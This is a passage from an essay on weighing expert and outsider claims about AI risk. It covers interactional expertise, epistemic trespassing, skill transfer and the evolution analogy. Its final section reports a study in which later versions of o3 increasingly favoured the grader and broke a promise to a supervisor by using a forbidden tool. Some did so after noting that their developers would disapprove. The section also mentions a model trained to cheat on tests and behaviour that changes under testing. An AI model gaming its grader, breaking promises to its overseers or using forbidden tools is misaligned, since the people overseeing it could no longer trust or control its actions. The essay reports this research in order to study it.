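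In their 2015 reply, Collins and Evans said they had never made the game a requirement. One could simply imagine playing it under ideal conditions, then ask which questions one would fail and whether those failures mattered. But they refused to loosen the definition, because they feared an "interactional expertise lite" that people could claim simply by caring about a subject. Their example was parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their child's autism. These parents had vivid experience and a great deal at stake, but they had not spent time among the specialists and could not tell which papers on vaccine safety deserved attention. Collins and Evans said any acceptable definition must rule out the claim that this experience made them experts on the cause of autism.

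Plaisance and Kennedy also cite a suggestion that a conversation should change both sides. By this standard, the activists would count as experts. But specialists can change their practice because of political pressure, and Collins and colleagues accept that the researchers would not have changed the trials without the activists' campaigning. A change in practice is therefore weak evidence that the person who caused it understood the science.

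Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask what we want from a speaker. An outsider who notices that researchers are taking something for granted is worth hearing, whatever their level of expertise, because the researchers can check the point. When a speaker asks us to accept a technical judgement that we cannot check, the stricter standard is safer. Collins and colleagues add that people have a claim to be heard because a decision affects them. That gives them a say in what society should do about AI but does not make their estimate of the danger more accurate.

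### Several fields in contention

The objection that matters most for AI risk came from a review of the book in American Scientist (2008). The reviewer thought the scheme made sense when one specialty is unquestionably relevant, but worked less well when several compete. In the lawsuits over whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects, judges had to decide whether to hear from epidemiologists, animal researchers, structural chemists or people who pool the results of earlier studies. Each group had contributory experts, so a judge could not use the classification to decide which field mattered.

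The reviewer also found the word "contributory" unclear. A scientific result depends on technicians, critics, grant reviewers and clerical staff as well as the paper's authors, and people in a laboratory may argue about which of them contributed.

Collins and colleagues partly answered both points in 2016. They introduced the term "target expertise" for the set of specialties that a decision needs, and acknowledged that this set depends on how people describe the problem. After the Chernobyl accident, British scientists treated the contamination of sheep pastures in Cumbria as a problem of radioactive half-lives, soil and vegetation, which did not call for farmers' expertise. If the scientists had asked how to farm sheep on radioactive pasture, they would have needed the farmers, who had contributory expertise in that but no credentials.

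But someone still has to choose the description. Collins and colleagues would give the job to specialists from the target field and social scientists who study expertise. This is rather circular, since we cannot pick the specialists until we know which field is the target. Splitting a claim into narrower questions, as Carlsmith did, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### "Contributory to what?"

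Asking what a speaker can contribute to is more informative than asking whether they are an AI expert. A scientist who trains models has contributory expertise in making current systems work, which is directly relevant to whether more capable ones are feasible. They will usually also know which machine-learning results their colleagues trust. That expertise does not extend to how a company will behave under competition, and it may not extend to safety testing, since surveys have found that AI researchers vary in their familiarity with safety concepts. It also needs to be current, so the date of a scientist's last hands-on work matters, even if the scientist is famous. Collins fell behind on one question within ten years, in a field that moves more slowly than AI.

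A safety researcher may have contributory expertise in testing existing models, for example in finding out whether a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Others with the same job title mostly write arguments about future systems. This takes skill, but they may have no more experience of experiments than a philosopher.

An engineer who has spent twenty years on aviation safety can do contributory work on how aircraft fail and how organisations report near misses, and she can ask an AI company whether anyone outside it investigates its accidents. To judge the company's safety tests, she needs technical referred expertise, and therefore enough contact with AI researchers to know where the analogy with aircraft fails. For example, an AI system might behave better because it has recognised that it is being tested, which a fuel pump cannot do. Experiments on the transfer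 of skill also give reason for caution about how much of her expertise carries over.

Philosophers help analyze arguments and, on Carlsmith's sixth premise, help work out what would count as a catastrophe. They can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing how models are trained. Collins and colleagues call this kind of help a deliverable. The specialists remain responsible for fitting it into their own work, as they would if they had hired someone to solve a set of equations. Michael Jordan overlooks this when he complains that many young people at AI companies come from philosophy. He also overlooks the possibility that a philosopher who has worked among AI researchers for years has gained interactional expertise.

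"Forum writer" is the least informative label, because it describes only where someone publishes. One forum writer may have read many papers but never spoken to a researcher, while another may run experiments and post the results. Years of discussion on a forum make a person fluent in the forum's way of talking rather than in that of researchers. Collins and Evans make a similar point about teaching assistants, whose expertise is in science as taught in classrooms, not in frontier research. A forum writer's fluency counts for more if people who do the relevant work take part in the discussion and correct mistakes.

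The head of an AI company has contributory expertise in running one. Few people know more about how such companies raise money, react to a rival's release or decide that a product is ready, and half of Carlsmith's third premise depends on these matters. Many company heads will also have the interactional expertise that managers of technical projects need. They have a lot of money at stake too, and listeners can take that into account without technical knowledge, as people do when a tobacco company pays for research.

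Collins and colleagues point out that people who know a workplace from the inside can reveal that it is breaking accepted standards of honest work, even if they do not understand the science. Such testimony from employees who speak out, as Jacob Coxon did, can show that we should distrust a company's safety results, but not what the correct results would have been.

### When nobody has done the work

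Nobody has contributory expertise in operating a superintelligence, because nobody has operated one. This is true of the model-trainer, the safety researcher and the company head, whatever their experience with existing systems.

Nobody can yet have interactional expertise in operating a superintelligence either. Collins argues that a person who has used a wheelchair from early in life could come to understand tennis just by talking with players. But some people must actually play tennis, or there would be no tennis talk to learn from, and nobody has yet operated a superintelligence. A newcomer can learn to talk about superintelligence as researchers do, and will then know which arguments they respect, but the researchers have never been able to correct what they say through experience of such a system.

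Experts can say something useful about a machine that has not yet run as designed. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise almost to the level required, and that the 4-kilometre detectors would gain the rest of their sensitivity from their extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the light in the instrument and which the large detectors would need. It had not. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring noise of its own, but thought this would take hard work to solve and was not a fundamental obstacle. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015.

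Barish could rely on well-understood physics and on a prototype that shared most of its design with the final machine. Today's AI models can serve as prototypes for some questions, and the people who train and test them can report what they have observed. We then have to ask, as Collins did, what will be different in the full-scale version. For instance, we cannot learn much about the far larger groups of agents that worry Kokotajlo from tests in which people read every log.

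Collins thought the decision about LIGO belonged to Barish, who had to take responsibility for it. But Collins also imagined a case in which gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines. Physicists normally stop mentioning doubts that are too small to affect their research. If lives were at stake, he thought, officials might need to hear those doubts, and people with interactional expertise might deserve more influence because they could raise these doubts. The physicists' estimate of the probability would stay the same. A doubt that an AI researcher reasonably ignores when planning an experiment may likewise matter to a legislature.

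### Questions to put to a speaker

Collins and Evans end their 2015 paper with tests for people who claim interactional expertise. The questions below adapt some of those tests to AI risk and add others.

1. Which part of this claim have you worked on yourself, and when did you last do that work?
2. How much time have you spent with the people who do the rest of it, and which of them has told you that you were wrong?
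3. Which published paper that supports your view do specialists ignore, and why?
4. What have specialists changed their minds about in the past two years?
5. What could a specialist ask that you would be unable to answer, and would it affect your conclusion?
6. If your experience comes from another field, where does the comparison with AI fail?
7. What will be different about the future system that nobody can test on a present one?

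A contributory expert should find the first question easy. The third and fourth are hard for someone who has only read the literature, and the sixth is hard for someone who brings knowledge from another field but hasn't learned much about AI. Even the best-qualified speaker may have only a partial answer to the seventh.

It is better to ask these questions in conversation, with follow-ups, because anyone can now get fluent written answers from a language model. The questioner should also have someone from the relevant field listen to the answers or read a transcript. In the 2015 game, the markers who knew nothing about the subject could not tell the physicists from the social scientists, and a senator's staff would probably do no better.

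## When speaking outside one's field is a reason for doubt

A listener who knows that a speaker has moved outside their own field still has to decide how much this should count against what the speaker says. Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field confidently judges a question in another, where they lack the evidence or the skills. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and did not find these effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign.

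Pauling knew as much as almost anyone about how molecules behave, but that was only part of the expertise needed to determine whether a vitamin helps people with cancer. Someone also has to run clinical trials and know how to interpret them.

### Missing evidence, missing skills, or both

People who speak outside their field may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. A statistician may have the skills to interpret an AI company's safety tests but never have seen the results, and could catch up in a week if the company shared its files. The company's chief executive may see every result but be unable to tell whether the tests were any good, and might need years of training to learn how. A chemist with strong opinions about AI may lack both the evidence and the skills.

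Ballantyne argues that trespassers who notice they are trespassing have a reason to be less confident in their answers. They have accepted an answer to a question that draws on both their own field and another. They know that the other field has relevant evidence, or skills for interpreting it, and that they are at best novices there. Judging without that evidence or those skills is not a reliable or responsible way to answer the question.

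Her reason is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, because it concerns how she formed the belief and does not bear directly on whether the belief is true. Pauling's lack of medical training is not evidence about what vitamin C does to a tumour. In public arguments, people often wrongly treat an opponent's missing credentials as support for their own side.

An expert might object that nobody has to use every source of evidence. A mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and another that takes hours, can sensibly skip the long one once she has run the quick one. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic knows her quick test is reliable by itself, whereas an expert who trespasses on another field has already recognised that answering the question takes both fields, and so has reason to doubt that her own is enough.

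An outsider can still investigate such a question responsibly without being entitled to a confident answer. Pauling could have suggested that vitamin C might help, asked clinicians to test the idea and accepted their findings. The philosopher Al Mele went further when scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. He was no longer a trespasser once he had learned enough of their work to understand how it bore on the debate.

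Few people have time to do that for every question that interests them, so Ballantyne recommends working with insiders. If a colleague from the other field tests your answer and thinks it sounds right, you have more reason to believe it. He admits that an outsider may not know whether the colleague is representative, or what to do if other qualified people disagree. Both problems are serious for AI, because an outsider can find a famous machine-learning researcher to approve either a warning (Hinton) or a reassurance (LeCun).

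### Three defences

Trespassers may defend their confidence by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne uses this defence against astrologers, who have skills he lacks but which he thinks establish nothing. But it is much easier to believe that a field is worthless than to know it. Many philosophers from other specialties have told him that a well-known problem in his own was "a complete waste of time". Trespassers may also claim that the other field's evidence would only support their view, but on disputed questions, different pieces of evidence usually support different answers.

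Another defence is that the speaker's own evidence is conclusive, but this is hard to reconcile with continuing debate among informed people. For example, an engineer who thinks that an off switch settles the question of AI risk has to explain why other engineers, who also know about off switches, are still worried.

Ballantyne expects many people who speak outside their field to say that their skills transfer. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for example, has said he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Even when skills do transfer, the person may lack evidence that people in the field have. A physicist whose statistical skills carry over perfectly to AI safety still has not seen the results of the field's tests.

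### How well skills transfer

Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century. They call it near transfer when someone uses a skill in a setting much like the one where they learned it, and far transfer when the setting is very different. Settings can differ in subject matter, place, purpose and the time that has passed.

One early success involved near transfer. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, boys at a Cincinnati elementary school fired BB guns at a small underwater target. Light bends at the surface of water, so a boy who aimed at where the target appeared to be would almost certainly miss. The experimenters explained this to only one of two groups, then changed the depth of the target. The boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it. But they were still doing the same task in the same place, and someone moving to an unrelated field could expect much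 less help from what they already knew.

The best-known test of whether people can apply a solution from one subject to another uses a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a military story before the puzzle with the same underlying solution, in which a general captures a fortress by having small groups of troops converge on it. Pedone and colleagues (2001) report that, across this and later experiments, about 10% of people solved the medical problem without a story and about 30% after reading one. Roughly another 50% solved it after a hint that the story might help.

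The results of this work are mixed, though Ballantyne cites it as an example of failed transfer. The story tripled the success rate even without a hint, and most people could use it once someone told them it was relevant, but they had trouble noticing this themselves. Outsiders can therefore help, because they may know a solution that insiders have never connected with their problem. However, the experimenters could give a good hint because they already knew that the two problems had the same structure, and nobody can give that kind of assurance about an analogy to superintelligence.

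Some professional skills do remain useful outside a person's specialty. In 1991 the psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school seniors to explain events at the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution, using fragmentary and inconsistent documents. The historians questioned the sources even when they were unfamiliar with the period, asking who had written each document and what the writer wanted. The students relied on their own experience, which misled them. Specialists in American history did best, but the historians as a group still did better than the students.

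People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. Experimenters asked middle-school pupils how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three quarters gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems. An expert used to answering every question with a number may do something similar with AI risk.

Ballantyne and Dunning conclude in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that skills are less likely to transfer the further someone moves from their own field. Good general habits of thinking do not remove this difficulty. "Consider the other side" is sensible advice, but a person has to know the field to know the other side's best case. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who says he can play bebop. We would ask the pianist to sit down and play. The comparison leaves out people who stay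 in a new field for a long time. Results from schoolchildren and volunteers who had minutes to solve a puzzle are weak evidence about a physicist who has spent five years testing AI models.

### Why trespassers often feel sure

Ballantyne explains trespassers' confidence with the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that people who know little about a subject also lack the knowledge to notice how little they know. The familiar evidence is a graph in which the people with the lowest test scores overestimate themselves the most.

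Critics have pointed out that the same graph can appear even if low scorers are no worse than anyone else at judging how they did. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses that they beat 60% of the others. People in the bottom quarter actually beat 12.5% on average, so they overestimate themselves by 47.5 points, while people in the top quarter beat 87.5% and underestimate themselves by 27.5. Luck adds to the pattern, since some people score badly because they had a bad day, and their guesses reflect how they usually do. The graph is therefore poor evidence that people's lack of skill keeps them from noticing it.

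Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) tested more directly whether people claim too much knowledge. They asked people how much they knew about personal finance, and then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of them made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they claimed to be with the made-up terms. In a similar experiment, warning people that some terms were invented did not remove the effect. The researchers also gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable, and these people then claimed more familiarity with invented places.

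Nobody can know an invented term, so the statistical objection to the graph does not apply here. But the participants were members of the public answering questions on a subject they felt they knew, not scientists speaking about another field. The result plausibly extends to trespassing, since a Nobel laureate has had many successes that could raise confidence as an easy quiz does, but the experiments do not test this. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* suggests another source of confidence. We generally think we understand how things work better than we do, perhaps because it is easy to rely on people who do understand them.

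### What exactly is wrong with trespassing

Pauling never accepted that he was trespassing, so Ballantyne's argument from what a trespasser notices barely applies to him. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, thinks an adequate account must explain what is wrong with trespassing even when the trespasser doesn't acknowledge it. The account must also explain why expertise matters, since many people with no expertise hold careless opinions too. DiPaolo thinks the wrong is an abuse of authority over novices, who have good reason to trust an expert, cannot easily see where the expertise stops, and end up trusting the expert on the wrong subject.

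This account is about what speakers owe their audience, while Ballantyne's is about what speakers should believe. It focuses on how a claim persuades people. If a chemist's argument about AI would be just as convincing from an unknown writer, the chemist is not relying on authority earned in chemistry. But people should probably ignore a claim that they would take seriously only because the chemist has a Nobel Prize.

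The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that when experts speak outside their field and an audience may take them to be speaking as experts, they should say that they are not. Gerken imagines a meteorologist who goes on television to discuss global warming and gets a question about marine life. She can answer if she first says the subject is outside her expertise. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, points out that this guideline could mean either that the disclaimer makes the answer acceptable or only that it reduces the harm. Satta thinks a disclaimer is not enough in court, partly because jurors will remember that the witness was an expert and forget the disclaimer. Television viewers may do the same, especially if they see only a clip.

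Other philosophers think Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who cross boundaries, because fields overlap. A nurse who notices that a doctor has ordered ten times the usual dose is judging a medical decision, but she knows enough about doses to do it, and a sensible doctor would welcome her comment. Fields also overlap in much work on AI. A security researcher who has never trained a model can see that a safety test leaves its answers where the model can read them. Gerken (2023), in *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration*, likewise argues that when scientists working together comment on one another's fields, they may hamper the work but may also improve it.

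*Friend or Foe?* (2024) defends people who work outside their field, arguing that some important discoveries would not have happened without them. This is a good reason to let outsiders speak but a weaker reason to believe any particular one, because histories of science cover the outsiders who turned out to be right much more than those who turned out to be wrong.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a position between Ballantyne and his critics. They think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they also need to know whom to defer to, and how. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of a debate very seriously and being careful about dissenting, rather than obeying. People learn how to defer well mainly through long experience in a field, which trespassers almost always lack.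 Collins found the same gap when he compared reading physics papers with spending time among physicists.

### Outsiders who solve problems

Distance from a field can be an advantage. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies' research laboratories had opened to outsiders. More than 12,000 scientists took part and chose which problems to work on. Solvers were more likely to win the further their field was from that of the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the different perspectives and methods that outsiders bring.

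The contest results may not justify trusting outsiders on AI risk, because of how the contests worked. The reviewers did not know who had submitted each solution, so a famous name was no help. A laboratory could test a promising idea and discard the rest. Most of the problems remained unsolved, but a bad entry did the company little harm.

If 70 outsiders each have a 1% chance of finding a solution that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%, and a test will show which one. Now suppose that 70 outsiders each offer an opinion about whether people will keep control of a superintelligence, and each opinion has a 1% chance of being well founded. One of them may be well founded, but no test can identify it, so anyone who chooses the most persuasive speaker may well choose one of the others.

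Researchers can check some of the claims that outsiders make about AI, but not all of them. If a biologist says that a safety test has a flaw, researchers can look for the flaw regardless of who suggested it. If the same biologist says that the chance of catastrophe is 40%, nobody can check the figure, so we have to judge it by what we know about the biologist.

### When no field owns the question

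Calling someone a trespasser implies that another field has the evidence and skills that the speaker lacks. No field yet has enough of either to say whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. A geologist has no good grounds for a confident answer, and a professor of machine learning may not either. On such a question, the charge gives every speaker a reason to be less confident but is little help in choosing between them.

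People may still claim the question for their own field. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* criticises Canadian guidelines on breast-cancer screening and suggests that epistemic trespassing is partly to blame for them. It objects that kidney specialists chaired the guideline panel in 2011 and 2018, and that the teams included no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. This is a reasonable objection if the question is what a mammogram can detect, but people trained to evaluate clinical trials have a strong claim to judge whether screening healthy women saves lives, even if they normally treat kidneys. Radiologists also have a financial interest in screening, because they are paid to read the scans. As with the sheep pastures in Cumbria, whoever describes the question largely decides whose expertise counts, and so who is trespassing.

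Researchers on AI risk have begun to set their own criteria for expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 people who qualified as experts because they had worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantive works on it. All but three met the experience requirement. These criteria are a reasonable way to find people who have had the chance to learn what the field knows, but they cannot establish how much the field knows, just as years of work in astrology would not show that astrology is sound.

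The field's standards are also unsettled, so an outsider accused of ignoring them can fairly ask which standards are meant. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is still proposing basic duties for researchers, such as being open, having others try to break their results, and auditing their own uncertainty.

Speaking outside one's field is therefore a stronger reason for doubt when the specialists have more knowledge that the speaker lacks. *Too humble for words*, by the philosopher Neil Levy, gives much the same conditions for reliable expert judgement as Kahneman and Klein, including clear and rapid feedback. Someone who dismisses vaccine researchers gives up a great deal of knowledge, while someone who ignores specialists' forecasts of politics thirty years ahead may lose very little.

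### Warnings and reassurances

People on both sides of the debate about AI speak outside their fields, though each side tends to notice this only in the other. LeCun and Hinton both risk doing so when they move from explaining how neural networks learn to predicting how people would respond to a danger.

In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an AI researcher with ten years in the field wrote that colleagues had dismissed outsiders who worried about extinction as ignorant, and their fears as science fiction. In the researcher's experience, those colleagues often did not know the arguments themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.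 Experts who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned, and the study suggests that sceptics may simply not know the safety literature. But concern could equally lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Some experts may also know instrumental convergence by another name.

People who warn of these risks also make claims outside their fields. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarises a 2021 essay by Alex Flint, who argued for taking AI risk seriously. One of his four premises is that rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger. A computer scientist who relies on this historical claim needs to know about the shifts that did not bring such danger. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in the academic literature on existential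 risk from AI. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims that often lacked support, according to a notice from Human-IST, a research institute at the University of Fribourg. These included models of accelerating growth, which economists could have helped to check, and speculative calculations of when a catastrophic tipping point would arrive.

A listener has to look at what each speaker doesn't know, because some gaps are easier to fill than others. A sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence could learn the argument in a few hours' reading. Reading may not help a worried writer who has made up a growth rate, because nobody may know the true rate.

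### How far to discount

Ballantyne does not specify how much less confident people should be when they speak outside their field, and there is no experimental estimate. Listeners can still apply the same standard to all such speakers.

If someone can check the claim, a reader can have it checked and disregard the speaker's field. If no one can, the reader can estimate how far they would change their mind if an expert on that question had made the claim, then reduce that change according to what the speaker lacks. The shares below are rough judgements, and a reader may prefer others.

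| What the speaker lacks | Share of an expert's influence | What would restore the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the claim falls where the two fields overlap | All | Nothing further |
| Evidence | About half | Studying the evidence, and learning which parts of it specialists distrust |
| Skills | About a quarter | Training, or close work with someone who has the skills |
| Both | Almost none | Long experience in the new field, or a record of good judgements there |

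In this table, missing skills count more against a speaker than missing evidence does, because skills take longer to acquire and because someone who misreads good evidence may become more confident in a mistake.

Giving less weight to people who speak outside their field reduces the effect of reassurances and warnings alike. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that current tests would miss a dangerous tendency in an AI model, and you would move 80% of the way towards the estimate of an expert on such tests. If the expert says 2%, you move to 30 − 0.8 × 28, or about 8%. If a statistician who has not seen the results says 2%, you move half as far, to about 19%. If the estimate were 90% instead, the expert would bring you up to 78% and the statistician to 54%.

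Now suppose the question is how governments would respond to a disaster caused by AI, and you would move only 20% of the way towards even the best expert's estimate. Starting again from 30%, you would move to about 24% if that expert estimated 2%, and to about 27% if someone who lacked the evidence did. Whether the speaker is outside their field makes little difference here, because you would give even the best expert's estimate little weight.

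It would be a mistake to heavily discount everyone's claims. In *Too humble for words*, Levy discusses experiments in which encouraging intellectual humility lowered people's confidence, even on subjects where experts are reliable, so they lost knowledge they had good reason to keep. Levy also argues, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, that a layperson who uses outward signs to choose between experts is doing something close to trespassing. A listener should also treat any conclusion reached this way as tentative.

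An expert's opinion carries less weight outside their field, and fame or a confident manner should not restore it. Admitting to being an outsider is honest and helps listeners discount the estimate, but it does not make the estimate better. Good judgements in the new field do restore weight, and so does approval from insiders, especially those who did not want to agree. Suppose an outsider's warning rested on a description of how today's models work, and LeCun rejected the warning but confirmed the description. His confirmation would count for more than the same one from Hinton, who has himself warned about AI.

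## Testing an intuition borrowed from another field

An argument can be better or worse than its author's expertise would suggest. In 1838 Charles Darwin, who had no training in economics, read Thomas Malthus's essay on population and took from it the point that living things multiply faster than their food. This held for plants and animals as well as people, and gave him the basis of natural selection. Lord Kelvin, one of the best physicists of the century, estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which a hot solid ball loses heat. Kelvin understood cooling well, but in 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if the Earth's interior could flow, heat would reach the surface from much deeper down, and the planet could be far older.

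Much of the argument about advanced AI borrows intuitions from other fields in this way. Such intuitions fail in distant fields often enough that readers should check the borrowed intuition itself, whoever is speaking. Five steps cover most of the possible errors.

1. State exactly which relation carries over. "Training an AI is like evolution" is not yet a claim that anyone could test.
2. Ask whether specialists in the home field accept that relation, in that form.
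3. Check that the mechanism behind it exists in AI.
4. List the differences that could break it, and say which way each would push the conclusion.
5. Look for direct evidence about AI that would make the analogy unnecessary.

Kelvin would have passed the first two steps and failed the third. Three arguments about AI borrowed from other fields, two from people who worry about AI and one from people who don't, show how the test works on harder cases.

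### Evolution and unintended goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and again with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave more descendants. After millions of years of this, people want sweet food, sex, friendship and status, and they use contraception and buy calorie-free sweeteners. In the same way, a company that trains an AI intensively towards one goal may get a system that pursues a different one.

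People who use the argument shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another. A stronger claim is that it usually does. Yudkowsky's confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone also requires that the mismatch be large and that people discover it too late to correct it.

Most biologists would accept that such a mismatch can happen. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe people as carrying out adaptations that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than trying to maximise reproduction itself. The severity of the mismatch is debatable. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), pointed out that eight billion people is a spectacular success by evolutionary standards, although birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to keep the population steady.

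The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution and AI training work differently. Evolution shaped people's desires indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain with some inborn rewards, such as pleasure in sugar. The brain then learns what to want over a lifetime. AI training repeatedly adjusts the network itself in response to what the network has just done. Pope therefore thinks we should compare training with one person's lifetime of learning. He also rejects the idea that evolution trained people on the savannah and then released them into the city. He sees growing up in each place as a separate training run with different data, because a modern child learns from modern rewards. Someone who loves ice cream, for example, learned to love it by eating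 it.

A defender of the analogy can concede most of this and still say that one case of selection producing minds with other goals shows that it can happen. Comparing AI training to a lifetime of learning is not very reassuring either, because when parents reward honesty, some children learn to be honest and others learn not to get caught. Companies also train a system on one set of tasks and then release it into different ones, which Pope says evolution did not do. His criticism is stronger against the claim that the mismatch will appear suddenly. He argues that human abilities rose sharply because culture let people pass on what they had learned, which genes could not do. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, since a network keeps what it learns.

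Part of the borrowing has since become exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They wanted to know how a trait that nobody is rewarding spreads during this process. Their derivation led to the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

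ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The last term is zero for any trait a reader could judge from the answer alone. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5, or 0.1, and the share that follows the hint rises from 50% to 60%.

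The team tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely matched the measured change in how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model, across versions in which the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time. In a simpler simulation, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones.

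The match is less impressive than it may sound, because the equation follows from the definitions. It would hold for any process that makes some things more common and others rarer, including changes in a bookshop's stock. Researchers can use it to decide what to measure and to explain how training can spread a habit by accident. But following hints is a habit, not a goal, so the equation does not show that the part of the evolutionary argument that frightens people applies to training.

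### What researchers found by studying training

For that part, researchers can look at what trained systems pursue. In a well-known early case, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) later studied more than 100 training sequences and observed how the resulting agents behaved in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

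Large language models are harder to study. A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The team changed what a model believed about its grader and looked at whether its behaviour changed too. The researchers came from OpenAI and from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

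The researchers generated two sets of fake news articles, memos and textbook passages, thousands of documents in all. In one set, the grader preferred one way of building a list in Python and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the two copies wrote. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a problem in early trials that made the conflict between grader and users necessary. When the documents gave only one party's wishes, a model would infer that the others wanted the same. One model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

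The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their preferences among the other parties changed little. After these tests of coding style, the researchers tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool.

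| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before seeing any documents. It sometimes did so after writing in its reasoning that its developers would disapprove.

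To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please a known party, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, against 33 for the same model without that training. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they cannot rule out some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. The effect may also depend on the model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One null result on a differently trained model does little to undermine the o3 finding, but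 it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

The o3 results support the worry that training can produce unintended goals, but they don't fit the analogy that made the worry popular. In that analogy, people don't care about what evolution selected them for. A reward-seeking model, however, pursues exactly what training selects for. The human equivalent would be someone who aimed only to leave as many descendants as possible, and hardly anyone is like that. AI developers also have intentions, which evolution did not, so what the developer wants, what the grader rewards and what the model pursues can all differ. Someone who relied on the evolution analogy alone would have looked for models that were indifferent to what training selects for, which is the wrong failure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* keeps the evolutionary vocabulary but argues that the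 assumptions behind reward-seeking also make a range of related motives plausible.

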